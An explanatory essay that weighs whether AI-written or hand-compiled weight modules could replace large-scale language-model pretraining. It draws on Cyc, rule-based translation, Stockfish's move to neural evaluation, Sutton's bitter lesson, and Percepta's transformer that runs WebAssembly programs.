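# Compiled modules as a replacement for large-scale pretraining

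## The claim and the five premises it needs

A compiled module is a part of an AI system whose behaviour comes from a written program or design rather than from training on examples. Its author can keep it as ordinary code beside a neural network or translate it into weights, the numbers inside the network. Several groups took the second approach in 2026. One company built a working computer out of the weights of a small transformer, the network design behind almost all language models, and AI agents wrote arithmetic and puzzle-solving skills into existing models without training them. These results suggest that AI systems might grow as software does, with programmers adding one part at a time. In its strongest form, the idea is that a developer could train a model a little, write in the remaining abilities module by module, and skip most of the expensive training that every leading language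 model now depends on.

### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). What it computes depends on its weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies and combines its inputs, layer after layer. Small models have millions of them and the largest have trillions. In ordinary practice nobody chooses these numbers. They start out random, and a method called gradient descent adjusts them. The method runs the network on some data, measures the error with a formula called the loss, L, works out how the loss would change if each weight w rose slightly, and moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

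w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. A training run repeats the step many thousands of times.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. The model trains on a very large body of text, and the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Predicting arbitrary text well takes grammar, facts, some arithmetic and some idea of what people are likely to do, so gradient descent builds a broad mixture of abilities that no one specified separately. Meijer observes in *Virtual Machinations* that many people picture the result as a database of compressed world knowledge, with weights in place of rows and columns.

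Post-training is any further training of a pretrained model to shape or strengthen its abilities. It can use worked examples (fine-tuning) or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gradient descent makes the rewarded attempts more likely. LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Distillation trains a smaller, cheaper model on the outputs of a larger one, so someone must first pay to train the larger model.

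Papailiopoulos (2026) writes in *Weight-Space Micromachines* that developers today teach a model a new skill either by training it on data that exercises the skill "and hoping nothing else breaks" or by wrapping the model in external tools. With training, the developer supplies examples or rewards and gets whatever algorithm gradient descent finds.

### Writing the weights instead

An ordinary compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions that a processor can run. Similarly, to compile an algorithm into weights, the author works out which weights would carry it out and writes them down.

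A small example shows how a network's weights can be set without training. A basic artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies ReLU, which keeps the total if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Let a and b each be 0 or 1. Then ReLU(a + b − 1) equals 1 only when both inputs are 1, which makes it the carry digit of the binary addition a + b. ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1) equals 1 only when exactly one input is 1, which makes it the sum digit. Two neurons with weights chosen by reasoning, without any examples of addition, therefore add two one-digit binary numbers correctly every time, and a chain of similar circuits adds longer numbers. Gradient descent might well find the same weights from examples, but it doesn't guarantee that it has.

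Inside a real language model the job is harder, because the module has to pick its inputs out of the activity of the host model (the pretrained model that receives it) and put its answer back where the host can use it. It also has to stay out of the way the rest of the time. Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, had an AI agent solve that second problem with gates. If h stands for the numbers arriving at a layer, the layer with its implant computes

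output = host(h) + g(h) · module(h)

where g, the gate, is a function that switches the module on for the inputs it is meant for and off for all others. Whenever g is exactly zero the module adds exactly zero, and the layer behaves as it did before the operation. The gate has to recognise the right inputs, of course, and text that closely resembles the module's task can still set it off.

Doing this by hand is slow, but in 2026 language models began to do it. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave the name weight-space programming to having a language model read, write or edit another network's weights directly, without gradient descent. This includes compilation, in which the model designs a procedure and turns it into weights, and work closer to repair, in which the model finds a fault in a trained network and corrects it.

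### Three claims of rising strength

It is easy to slide from one claim about compiled modules to another that needs far more evidence. Three claims need separate names.

The add-on claim is that modules can add skills to a pretrained model. A researcher can test this by measuring the same model with and without the module and checking that nothing else has changed.

The reduction claim is that modules lower the amount of pretraining a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. A test of this claim must compare the resources needed to reach the same ability, across a wide range of tasks, with and without modules.

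The replacement claim is that a model with little pretraining and enough modules can do what a heavily pretrained model does, including tasks nobody thought to write a module for.

Evidence for the add-on claim supports the other two claims less than it may seem to. With Rivadeneira Quintero's modules, a model with 1.5 billion weights has a higher average score than its 7-billion-weight sibling on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. But the modules cover six of the benchmark's 24 subtasks, and scores on the other 18 did not change. The small model's average rose because it became nearly perfect at a few subtasks. It did not acquire the rest of the larger model's abilities, and the modules did not reduce its own pretraining, so the result does not show the large saving in pretraining that it appears to.

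### What replacement would require

The replacement claim follows only if all five premises hold. A modest version of each is enough for adding a skill, but replacing pretraining requires a much stronger version.

Expressivity, the premise that weights can hold any algorithm, is the most secure of the five. The two-neuron adder above supports it, and theorists have shown that variants of the transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer. In 2023 Papailiopoulos's co-authors picked by hand the weights of a transformer that, when run in a loop, executed programs, including a calculator. But expressivity does not guarantee that the result is of practical use. Tzamos (2026) writes in *Can LLMs Be Computers?* that a model may be able to simulate a computer and "still be a terrible computer in practice", because each simple operation can take a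 long series of steps. A proof that suitable weights exist also does not identify them.

Coverage is the premise that the abilities that matter can be specified as algorithms. For replacement, a human or an AI must be able to write the specification without first fitting it to data. Without that condition the premise would be trivially true, since a trained network is itself a very long algorithm. Some tasks are easy to specify. One BIG-Bench Hard subtask gives a chain of people who each say whether another is lying, and its module relies on a single rule: answer yes if the number of lie words is even. Others are harder. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) lists alerting on important log lines, repairing malformed data files and ranking search results by intent among everyday programming jobs that "resist clean rule-based implementation". No theory predicts which tasks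 will be hard to specify. Programmers know from experience that recognising a dog in a photograph is easy for a trained network and very hard to write as code, but they cannot derive this from a description of the task.

Coverage must also include plain facts. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, pointed out that no amount of general reasoning ability lets a learner guess the vocabulary of Chinese, and that most of the content of a field such as biology is contingent in the same way. A system without large-scale pretraining would need another source for these facts. Storing them is not hard in itself, but the system would need a very large number of them, as well as the half-stated knowledge about how things usually go that a model picks up from text and that no one has ever listed.

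Composition is the premise that modules can be added without damaging one another. Gates make the modest version plausible, because a module that outputs exactly zero cannot interfere with anything. But a thousand modules form 499,500 pairs, and any pair whose triggers overlap may conflict. Useful modules must also work together, with the output of one serving as the input of the next, and gating alone does not provide this. Drexler cites engineering teams, market economies and large software systems as precedents for getting broad competence out of narrow specialists. Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing and reusing small programs, is a warning. Its skill library started with sensible entries such as crafting a chest, but later filled up with entries for catching five fish safely and a second version of mining five pieces of coal.

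Routing is the premise that a small learned core can tell which module to use. Existing systems largely avoid the hard version of this problem. Rivadeneira Quintero's module for tracking shuffled objects switches on when it detects the fixed instructions that accompany that task, and some of the modules lose accuracy when the wording changes. Papailiopoulos goes further and uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to rely on its implants and when to ignore a faulty one, but that model has already been pretrained. If a customer's rambling complaint about a bill contains a calculation that needs checking, the router has to recognize that the message calls for a multiplication and identify which figures to multiply. This is harder than the multiplication itself because it takes an understanding of ordinary language, which pretraining supplies. Drexler made a related point when he wrote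 that breaking tasks into narrower subtasks "is itself a specialty". If the router needs most of the abilities that the modules were supposed to replace, the core will not be small.

Cost is the premise that writing modules is cheaper than learning them. For N modules at an average price c, replacement pays only if

cost of the core + N · c + upkeep < cost of pretraining

The left side grows with every ability on the list, and upkeep grows faster than the list does if composition is imperfect. Pretraining is a single, very large expense that produces many abilities together. Until recently, c alone was high enough to rule out the replacement. Papailiopoulos recalls that "handwriting even small circuits was painful", which is why his group's 2023 hope of attaching hand-built circuits to trained models came to nothing at the time. Agents have greatly reduced c, but whether it is low enough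 is an open question. Richard Sutton's argument that hand-built knowledge loses in the long run to general methods that use more computing power is a strong reason for doubt.

That inequality omits the cost of pretraining the models that write the modules, which are among the most heavily pretrained in existence. GPT-6 Astra wrote the networks in the MIT experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote Rivadeneira Quintero's later modules, and Gemini 4 Neon designed the compiler in a further project by Kim, *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*. If good modules need a frontier model to write them, then somebody has already paid for large-scale pretraining, and the saving goes to whoever builds the second system, as it does in distillation. A fair reply is that one model can write modules for thousands of systems, which makes its pretraining cost per module negligible. That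 would help the reduction claim a good deal, but it would not show that the world can do without pretraining.

Coverage and routing look like the weakest premises because both require someone to specify in advance what a model learns in pretraining without anyone specifying it.

### Who claims what

Percepta, a company that builds AI systems for large institutions, uses the language of software most directly. Its March 2026 post, by Tzamos and others, describes a transformer whose weights contain an interpreter for computer programs. Tzamos writes that software ecosystems grow by accumulating modules and reusable components, and that a similar process "may eventually occur inside AI systems", so that new capabilities "connect to the existing circuit without retraining the whole system". The post even suggests a form of training in which developers write "parts of the model directly". But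 abstract reasoning and planning would stay with the ordinary trained network, and the stated aim is to combine learned representations with compiled algorithms. Percepta is therefore making the add-on claim, though it sees room for many add-ons.

The MIT group's prediction is bolder in tone. Takehi and colleagues write that network weights "will soon be natively optimized by LLMs that deliberately reason about ...". They contrast this with Adam and Muon, the standard formulas that decide the size and direction of each step in gradient descent. The forecast is therefore about what does the optimising. If it came true in full, it could radically change pretraining, but it does not imply that abilities separate into modules or that a model could do without a huge body of text. The experiments support a still narrower claim. Maier (2026), who sorted them by strength of evidence in *Weight-Space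 Programming*, notes that the most striking repair of a language model removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability, as the MIT group acknowledges.

The two authors who attach modules to language models both clearly state the limits of what the modules do. Papailiopoulos describes his implants as small machines attached to a frozen model, and the hope he quotes from 2023 was to enhance "trained language models". Rivadeneira Quintero says the modules add specific capabilities and "do not make the model better in general".

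Kim comes closest to the reduction claim. An AI-written program counts patterns in a large body of text and stores them as tables, without gradient descent. These tables make up 97% of the finished model's stored weights. Kim then trains a conventional network on top of them, and estimates that the tables help about as much as making that network 1.5 times larger. This saves trained weights in a small model, but the method still relies on gradient descent and tens of billions of tokens of text.

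Conjecture, an AI company with a strong interest in safety, has a similar proposal, but its main motive is control. It wants people to understand what they add to a system when they add it. Its roadmap for 2025 and beyond describes AI as "cognitive software" that engineers should write, test and maintain in small, legible pieces. The roadmap starts with better infrastructure, followed by a new programming language and then methods for combining many small skills. Its most speculative element is an "empty" language model, which would still need training to learn patterns without facts, and would then receive the facts one by one. Conjecture judged this model too expensive to build and worked on fine-tuning existing models in the meantime.

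Some people who write about AI safety expect general AI to consist of many different kinds of components. One version has about five types of neural-network block, a few dozen classical algorithms to direct them, and around a dozen tools, such as a physics simulator and a theorem prover. The blocks are trained networks, so the prediction is about architecture and doesn't imply that pretraining will be replaced. Drexler's much earlier proposal is also modular, but its specialists acquire their knowledge by being taught. He uses "distillation" in an unusual sense, to mean compressing an AI system into the most compact learner that can still learn anything. He also assumed a very capable AI system as the starting point.

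None of these people has made the replacement claim. It extrapolates from what they do say, and anyone who makes it should bear the burden of proof.

### Why forecasters care

Many forecasts of AI progress rely on computing power. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or training compute, help forecasters estimate what a larger training run will achieve, and the supply of chips limits how soon anyone can carry one out. If the replacement claim were true, this reasoning would no longer hold, because a small group with modest hardware and a good library of modules might match a leading laboratory, and no one could predict this from chip sales. Policies that restrict chip exports, or that apply only to training runs above a certain size, would miss such a group. At least one proponent of the many-components view has concluded that containment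 through computing power will be short-lived, and would control access to training data instead. The weaker claims have much milder consequences. If modules only add skills, the host still needs its pretraining and the forecasts barely change. If modules reduce pretraining by some factor, the forecasts shift by a calculable amount. If training compute grew fourfold a year, a tenfold saving would bring a given ability forward by about twenty months. As long as the best modules come from frontier models, a limit on computing power still restricts whoever trains those models.

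## Hand-coded knowledge, language and chess

Researchers were trying to hand-code intelligence piece by piece decades before anyone compiled a program into a transformer. Most of them wrote their modules as ordinary code or logic, so their results are weak evidence about what a transformer can express. But they are the best available record of how much of an ability people managed to specify by hand, and of the effort and money it took.

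### Cyc

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, the largest of these attempts, in 1984. Expert systems, the rule-based programs of the time, could be very narrow. One medical program diagnosed Lenat's rusty car with measles after he reported reddish spots, because its rules didn't cover cars. Lenat wanted to supply the missing common sense by writing it out in formal logic.

*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of the facts Lenat's team wrote: people have to be awake to eat, you can usually see someone's nose but not their heart, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave such facts out because every reader already knows them.

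Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, use a simple deduction about Andorra to illustrate the kind of reasoning they want from a machine. In a simplified form of Cyc's notation, the knowledge base would need one fact and one rule:

(isa Andorra Country)

(implies (isa ?X Country) (hasBorders ?X))

Suppose a user asks whether Andorra has borders. The inference engine, the program that draws conclusions, searches for a rule that ends in "hasBorders" and sets ?X to Andorra. It then checks whether Andorra is a country. The knowledge base contains that fact, so the engine answers yes and can print the rule and the fact as its explanation. For longer arguments, the engine chains many such steps.

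Most assertions are less simple than this because they have exceptions. For example, nobody can see a nose in a dark room, and a heart surgeon can see a heart. Lenat's team therefore treated assertions as true by default and filed each one under contexts that state its assumptions, such as adequate light. General rules greatly reduced the number of entries the team had to write. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and a single rule that professions are mostly independent of one another replaced around a million entries such as "surgeons are rarely masons".

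By 1995 the team had put in 100 person-years of work and written about a million assertions. Liu's long 2025 retrospective, *Cyc*, gives the eventual totals as 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. In 1986 Lenat had estimated that the job would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much. With the doubling, his labour estimate was about right, but his rule estimate was still too low by a factor of about sixty (though rules and assertions are not quite the same unit). The project had still not produced general common sense.

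Liu estimates that the price of an assertion fell from about $5 between 1990 and 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015. Perhaps the knowledge already in the system made new knowledge easier to add, as Lenat had hoped. Liu also offers another explanation, that many later assertions formalised business rules customers had already written down, which is much easier than working out common-sense knowledge.

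Cyc did have paying customers. It powered a database on terrorism for the US government, with more than 200,000 assertions about people, groups and attacks. The Cleveland Clinic had been using it for years to find heart patients who met the criteria of a study when MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Lenat considered the system ready for commercial use. Lenat later said that the clinic's project needed 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions used to answer the clinic's queries were already in Cyc. This is the best evidence for the modular view in Cyc's history, because with a library of reusable parts, each new project should need few additions.

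It is hard to know how far to trust that figure. Former employees have described programmers hand-coding algorithms to get a customer's project working. If so, Cyc would be a good platform for specialised software and not much more. Liu treats their accounts as unverified. Cycorp, which owns Cyc, could have resolved this by testing the system on public benchmarks, but it never did.

Lenat planned for his staff to enter knowledge by hand only until Cyc had enough to understand ordinary text, after which it would learn the rest by reading. In 1995 he had high hopes that this would happen within ten years. But in 2006 Cycorp's method for turning English into logic was still correct only about half the time, and in 2023 staff were still checking every new assertion by hand.

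Gaps in hand-coded knowledge were hard to find. An early version of Cyc concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. The knowledge base contained the principle that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, but nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep roughly its original shape. Someone who notices an omission like this can repair it quickly. But coverage requires listing the omissions in advance, and no one had a procedure for doing that.

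Growth also made the system harder to run. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that inference becomes much too slow if the logic is rich enough to express anything people can say in English. Cycorp therefore wrote more than a thousand specialised inference engines, each fast on a narrow class of problems. It eventually switched off the most general engine because the system ran faster without it. The cost of the specialised engines belongs in the upkeep term of the cost inequality, and an estimate based only on the price of assertions would omit it.

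### Translation and grammar

Turning English into logic, the step that held Cyc back, is closely related to the central problem of rule-based translation. A typical rule-based system parsed a sentence with a hand-written grammar, looked up the words in a bilingual dictionary and rearranged the result to suit the target language. Linguists had to write a set of rules for each direction of every language pair, so n languages needed n(n − 1) sets, or 90 for ten languages. Some groups hoped to reduce this number with an interlingua, an artificial language that represents meaning. Each real language then needs only one converter into the interlingua and one out of it, so ten languages need 20 converters.

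However, grammar doesn't always determine what a word means. "The box is in the pen" and "the pen is in the box" have the same structure, and a translator has to know something about the sizes of boxes, writing pens and animal pens to choose the right word for "pen". In 1995 Lenat used these sentences to argue that statistics about which words occur together could not identify the right meaning, so someone would have to write the knowledge in.

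Statistical translation made progress without doing so. Around 1990, researchers at IBM took the English and French records of the Canadian parliament and estimated from them which words and phrases correspond. To translate a French sentence f, their system looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) · P(f | e)

where P(e) is the probability of e as a piece of English and P(f | e) is the probability of f as its translation. Both probabilities came from data. More text gave better estimates, and by 2007 Google was using around a trillion words. From about 2016, neural networks that learn the whole mapping from pairs of sentences took over from the statistical systems.

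The software company ABBYY started building an interlingua-based translator with hand-written rules in the 1990s and spent over $80 million on the technology. In the early 2010s it concluded that it could not compete with Google's statistical system and turned to other uses of its knowledge base.

The statistical systems also needed human labour, but other people had already done it. Parliamentary translators had dealt with thousands of awkward cases as part of their jobs, without stating a rule for any of them. A learning system can use the work of people who perform a task well but can't explain how, whereas whoever writes a compiled module needs the explanation. Language models now handle the pen sentences easily. As Liu notes, Lenat and Marcus accepted in their 2023 paper that ChatGPT was often better than Cyc at understanding English, and proposed combining the two approaches.

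One programmer has tried writing language rules directly into a transformer. *Hard-Coding Neural Computation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes small networks that translate English into French, judge whether a sentence is grammatical and detect whether a review is favourable. The programmer chose all the weights by inspection, without gradient descent. The translator works on about 150 sentences and the grammar checker on a couple of hundred.

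The method gives each direction in the network's internal space a readable label, so the word "apple" is represented as the sum of the directions "apple", "noun" and "singular". Grammar rules then use attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between words. Each word has a query vector and a key vector, and it takes in most information from the words whose keys have the largest dot product with its query. To check that an adjective has a noun to modify, the author points adjectives' queries and nouns' keys in the same direction. In "She saw a red apple", the query of "red" matches the key of "apple", so "red" is marked as valid. In "She saw a red", there is no noun to match, so "red" gets no mark and a later layer can reject the sentence.

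The author admits that this rule has ordinary exceptions, such as ordering "a red" when choosing wine. The grammar checker is 1,800 lines long, even for such a small set of sentences.

The post aims to match a trained transformer of similar size on a modern dataset, which the author thinks "might require several people-years of focused effort". That estimate is almost certainly far too low, since Cyc took hundreds of times as much labour and never learned to read reliably. One reader objected that rule-based language systems had failed before and that moving the same rules into weights inherits their problems. The author replied by suggesting ways to bring learning back in, such as starting ordinary training from the hand-coded weights or letting gradient descent propose rules for a person to add.

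Another reader described a more encouraging case from computer vision. Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks, spent a few hours replacing a trained network's curve-detecting neurons with handwritten ones. His versions recovered about 60% of the accuracy the network loses when those neurons are removed. But Olah could study the trained neurons before writing his own, so the result gives little support to the coverage premise.

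### Chess

A chess engine combines search with evaluation. The search explores sequences of moves and replies, and discards those that cannot affect the choice of move. It can rarely reach the end of the game, so an evaluation function estimates how good each position is where the search stops. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, originally used a hand-written search and a hand-written evaluation function. The evaluation function combined many chess concepts that experts had turned into formulas, which Stockfish's developers tuned through huge numbers of automated test games.

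In August 2020 the developers added an alternative, NNUE, a small neural network that takes the basic position as input. Each move changes only a few of the inputs, so the engine can update the network's output quickly on an ordinary processor. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network was trained on evaluations of millions of positions, produced by searches of moderate depth. Those evaluations presumably came from engines that used the old hand-written formulas, in which case the knowledge in those formulas helped train the network.

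The search method stayed the same, which makes the comparison unusually clean. In 60,000 fast games the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of 92.8 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. A player with an advantage of D Elo points expects to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game, counting a draw as half a point, so this gain corresponds to 63% of the available points. A second test, with longer games and more processing power, gave 89.5. As the networks improved, the gap widened to about 250 points, or roughly 81%.

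Stockfish kept the old evaluation alongside the network for three years, partly in the hope of using its concepts as extra inputs to the network or the search, but this did not work out. According to the note on the code change that deleted it, reproduced in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, the old evaluation was probably the best of its class and made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code. It was last used to assess positions that one side had nearly won on material, where speed mattered more than accuracy. Removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by about 2 Elo points in tests of 100,000 games each.

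Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first official version without the hand-coded evaluation. Its release notes list a gain of up to 27 Elo points over the previous version, but that reflects all the changes, including a second, smaller network that took over the quick assessments. By 2026, with version 18, Stockfish's developers were training its networks on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Lc0, another neural-network engine.

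Chess is therefore a mixed result for hand-written modules. Programmers can specify search exactly, because the rules determine which moves are legal and what counts as a win, and no trained network has replaced it in Stockfish. But judging a position at a glance is harder to specify. Strong players can name many of the things they look for, and the best formulas made from those concepts were good enough to beat every human, but they were much worse than what a small network learned from examples.

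### The bitter lesson and cheap labour

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that outcomes like these are the rule in AI. His argument has four premises:

1. The cost of computation falls exponentially, so in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, vastly more of it becomes available.
2. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.
3. Building in human knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the added complexity makes it harder to benefit from more computation.
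4. The contents of minds are endlessly complex, so there is no simple version of them to build in.

He concludes that developers should build in only methods for making discoveries, not the discoveries people have already made. Stockfish's search fits this view, since search is one of the two methods he recommends.

Sutton takes his historical evidence from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, for example, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Search or learning turned out to work well on all of these problems. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks how far that set of problems extends, and Sutton's essay does not answer that question. Nobody has found it worthwhile to replace payroll software with a network trained on payslips. Even in vision, as Sutton acknowledges, modern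 networks keep some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image.

A defender of compiled modules would do better to accept the examples and point out that in all of them the knowledge had to be written in by people, who are slow and expensive. Sutton himself complains that building knowledge by hand takes time away from general methods. AI agents now write code cheaply, including the skill modules of 2026, and more computing power lets more agents run. Module writing therefore now improves with computation, which greatly weakens the third premise.

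This greatly strengthens the cost premise. If an agent could write and check an assertion for one cent, 30 million assertions would cost $300,000. Agents could also do much of the upkeep, such as finding conflicts between rules and rewriting old ones.

It helps much less with coverage, because a shortage of labour does not explain all of the failures. Stockfish's hand-written evaluation had years of expert attention, a narrow domain with exact rules and an automatic test for every proposed improvement, yet the learned network beat it by about 90 points when it was introduced. More programmers would no doubt have improved the formulas a little, but they would still have needed to know what to write.

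Agents do have one advantage over Lenat's staff: a language model has learned an enormous amount of what people leave unsaid, and could write out millions of such assertions. But it learned this in pretraining, which somebody has to pay for first. An agent can also discover things that nobody knew, by writing a thousand versions of a module and keeping whichever scores best. This seems consistent with Sutton's view that "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us". But the agent needs a reliable way to score its attempts, which chess and arithmetic provide and the long tail of everyday skills mostly does not. If the score comes from a large collection of examples, the agent is still fitting data.

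Cheap labour does not strengthen the routing premise. Users of the Cleveland Clinic's system had to type questions in a restricted style and pick the right interpretation from a list that Cyc suggested. Large-scale pretraining eventually produced software that can work out what a person wants from an ordinary question.

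## A computer compiled into a transformer

Percepta's compiled transformer tests the expressivity premise far more directly than Cyc or the chess engines did. The company's March 2026 post, listed in its *Field Notes*, reports that the transformer runs arbitrary C programs for millions of steps without an outside interpreter.

The system follows several earlier attempts to compile programs into transformers. In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP, a programming language whose two main operations imitate attention. "Select" sets which positions in the text each position attends to, and "aggregate" averages the values there (*Learning Transformer Programs*, 2023). Lindner and colleagues wrote *Tracr* (2023), a compiler that turns RASP programs into weights, to give researchers who study the inner workings of networks examples whose algorithm was already known. One example finds what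 fraction of the tokens so far are "x" by averaging a value that is 1 for every "x" and 0 for anything else. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Papailiopoulos and others built a looped transformer by hand that kept both the program and its memory in the input. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) reports that this design needed ten layers for a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is zero or less. This instruction alone is enough to build any program, though the program may need a great many steps. In *ALTA* (2024), Shaw and colleagues added loops to the RASP approach and compiled a procedure that adds numbers of any length.

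### A trace instead of a memory

Percepta's model has 7 layers and represents each token as 36 numbers. Going by the code in the post, the layers contain about 63,500 weights, not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. The model in Rivadeneira Quintero's experiments has 1.5 billion weights, over 20,000 times as many.

The weights hold an interpreter, a program that reads instructions one at a time and carries them out. It runs WebAssembly, a simple low-level language that web browsers can run and ordinary compilers can produce from C. The user supplies the program to be run as tokens in the prompt, so the same weights that run a Sudoku solver would also run a payroll program.

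A processor overwrites its memory as it works, but a transformer can only read its earlier tokens and add new ones. Percepta therefore records the computation as a trace that only grows.

Suppose the program adds 3 and 5. WebAssembly does arithmetic on a stack, a pile of numbers that instructions take their inputs from. The model writes 3 and records that the stack has grown by one, then does the same for 5. For the addition, it writes 8 and records a change of −1, because adding removes two numbers and puts one back. It then outputs 8 and halts. Each instruction takes at most five tokens.

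The model also needs the height of the stack. The trace doesn't include it, but the model can compute it by adding up the changes. If an attention head gives every earlier entry the same key, it returns the average of their values. For changes of +1, +1 and −1, the average is one third, and multiplying it by the number of entries, 3, gives a height of 1. The model tracks its position in the program the same way.

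Reading the numbers is harder. To add, the model must find the values the program last wrote to the top two positions of the stack, and in a long execution those entries could be anywhere among millions of tokens.

### Looking up an address

Percepta uses hard-max attention, in which a head reads only the earlier entry whose key has the largest dot product with the query, or the average of those entries if several tie. So for a head to read address i, the key for address i must have a larger dot product with the query than any other key.

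Keys made of one number can't do this. The score would be the query times the key, which rises or falls steadily as the key grows, so the winner would always be the largest or smallest key. Two numbers are enough. The key for address j is (2j, −j²), the query for address i is (i, 1), and their dot product is

score = 2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The i² is the same for every key, so the score depends only on how far j is from i, and it is largest when they are equal. A query for address 3 is (3, 1), and it gives these scores:

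| Address j | Key | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 5 |
| 2 | (4, −4) | 8 |
| 3 | (6, −9) | 9 |
| 4 | (8, −16) | 8 |
| 5 | (10, −25) | 5 |

The minus sign matters. With +j² the score would keep rising with j, and the head would read the highest address whatever the query.

Programs often write to the same address many times, and the head must return the latest value. One way to do this is to add a tiny bonus, which grows with time, to the key's second number. The newest entry for address 3 then scores slightly more than the older ones. As long as the bonuses stay below 1, no entry for address 2 or 4 can outscore it.

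The scheme needs precise arithmetic, because the right address scores only 1 higher than its neighbours, while the numbers involved grow with the square of the address. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent every whole number only up to 256, so the head could start confusing neighbouring addresses just above 16. The 32-bit format raises the limit to about 4,000 and the 64-bit format to about 95 million. Turkcan's design avoids the problem by writing addresses in binary, as ten digits that are each +1 or −1. An exact match scores 10 and anything else scores at most 8, but each key needs ten numbers.

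So far the lookup is correct but slow. A standard transformer scores every earlier entry at each step, so the millionth token needs a million dot products per head, and a run of a million tokens needs about 500 billion. Percepta speeds this up by treating the keys as points on a plane and the query as a direction. The highest-scoring key is the point farthest in that direction, and it always lies on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. The time bonus places a newer entry directly above the entries it replaces, so the old ones fall inside the outline and the search can ignore them.

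The points on the outline are also in order, so the best match can be found by binary search. Moving from address j to j + 1 changes the score by 2(i − j) − 1, which is positive if j is below i and negative otherwise. Comparing two neighbours therefore rules out half of the remaining addresses. Searching a million addresses takes twenty comparisons, so a run of a million tokens needs about 20 million comparisons per head instead of 500 billion dot products.

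Percepta calls this attention "exponentially faster" because the time a lookup takes grows with the logarithm of the trace's length instead of the length itself. The shortcut works because each key has two numbers. Percepta thinks it could extend to three, but it quickly becomes less efficient after that, and heads in large language models typically use 64 or more. A large model could instead have many more heads of two numbers each. Percepta says such models train efficiently, but it doesn't yet know how capable they would be at scale.

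### Results, code and rebuilds

Percepta reports that the model produces more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor. Percepta's main demonstration is a Sudoku solver, written as a normal program and compiled to WebAssembly. The system solved every puzzle in the hard Sudoku benchmarks Percepta used. It also solved a famously difficult puzzle by Arto Inkala in under three minutes, enough time at that speed for a trace of about five million tokens.

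Percepta's result is good evidence against some researchers' argument that models which generate one token at a time are unsuited to Sudoku because they can't take back a wrong digit. The solver can write down a guess, run into a contradiction, and write down a return to an earlier position. The main achievement is executing millions of steps exactly. The perfect score shows little beyond this, because a correct solver will solve every puzzle if the machine executes it exactly.

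The executor's weights seem to have been set without training. The post says at one point that the prototype "learns an interpreter", but it also refers to the "compilation machinery" that generates the weights, and the code Percepta later released calculates them directly. Percepta treats pairing the executor with a general language model as future work, so the demonstrations don't show how the two would interact.

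The post appeared without code or weights. Later in March, Percepta published *transformer-vm*, its compiler and fast lookup method, under an open-source licence. *mlx-transformer-vm*, an independent and unfinished port, lists the main parts of the original, including a language for describing the machine as a graph of operations, an evaluator that runs the graph exactly without a transformer, and a component that computes the weights. A "specialize" command presumably builds one program into the weights so that the prompt needn't contain it.

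At least one person had already rebuilt the system from the post alone. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, on austegard.com, describes how a software architect with no machine learning background asked an AI agent to test Percepta's claims. The agent wrote about 6,000 lines of Python in a day and a half, on a cloud computer without a graphics chip. Its machine has 12 instructions and 964 compiled weights. The machine's trace matched an ordinary interpreter's token for token on every test program, including Fibonacci numbers and multiplication by repeated addition.

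The rebuild also supports the speed claim, with a qualification. At 50,000 entries, the fast lookup was 35 times faster than scoring every key. This is well below the factor of around 3,000 suggested by counting comparisons, because processors are very good at long, regular scans and binary search has more overhead per comparison. The advantage grows with the length of the trace. The agent also found that the gain came from the ordering of the scores and had little to do with the size of the hull. This makes sense because the keys lie on a parabola, so if each address has only one entry, every key is on the hull.

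The agent also spent five of its thirteen phases trying to train the executor, which Percepta never claimed to do. The trained model learned to fetch both numbers perfectly but couldn't reliably add them, and at best it produced 39 perfect traces out of 50. Compilation then worked immediately. This is some evidence that writing weights directly works better than learning them for exact arithmetic, although a small experiment run without a GPU is weak evidence about the limits of training. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes a transformer that learned from execution traces to interpret a small programming language.

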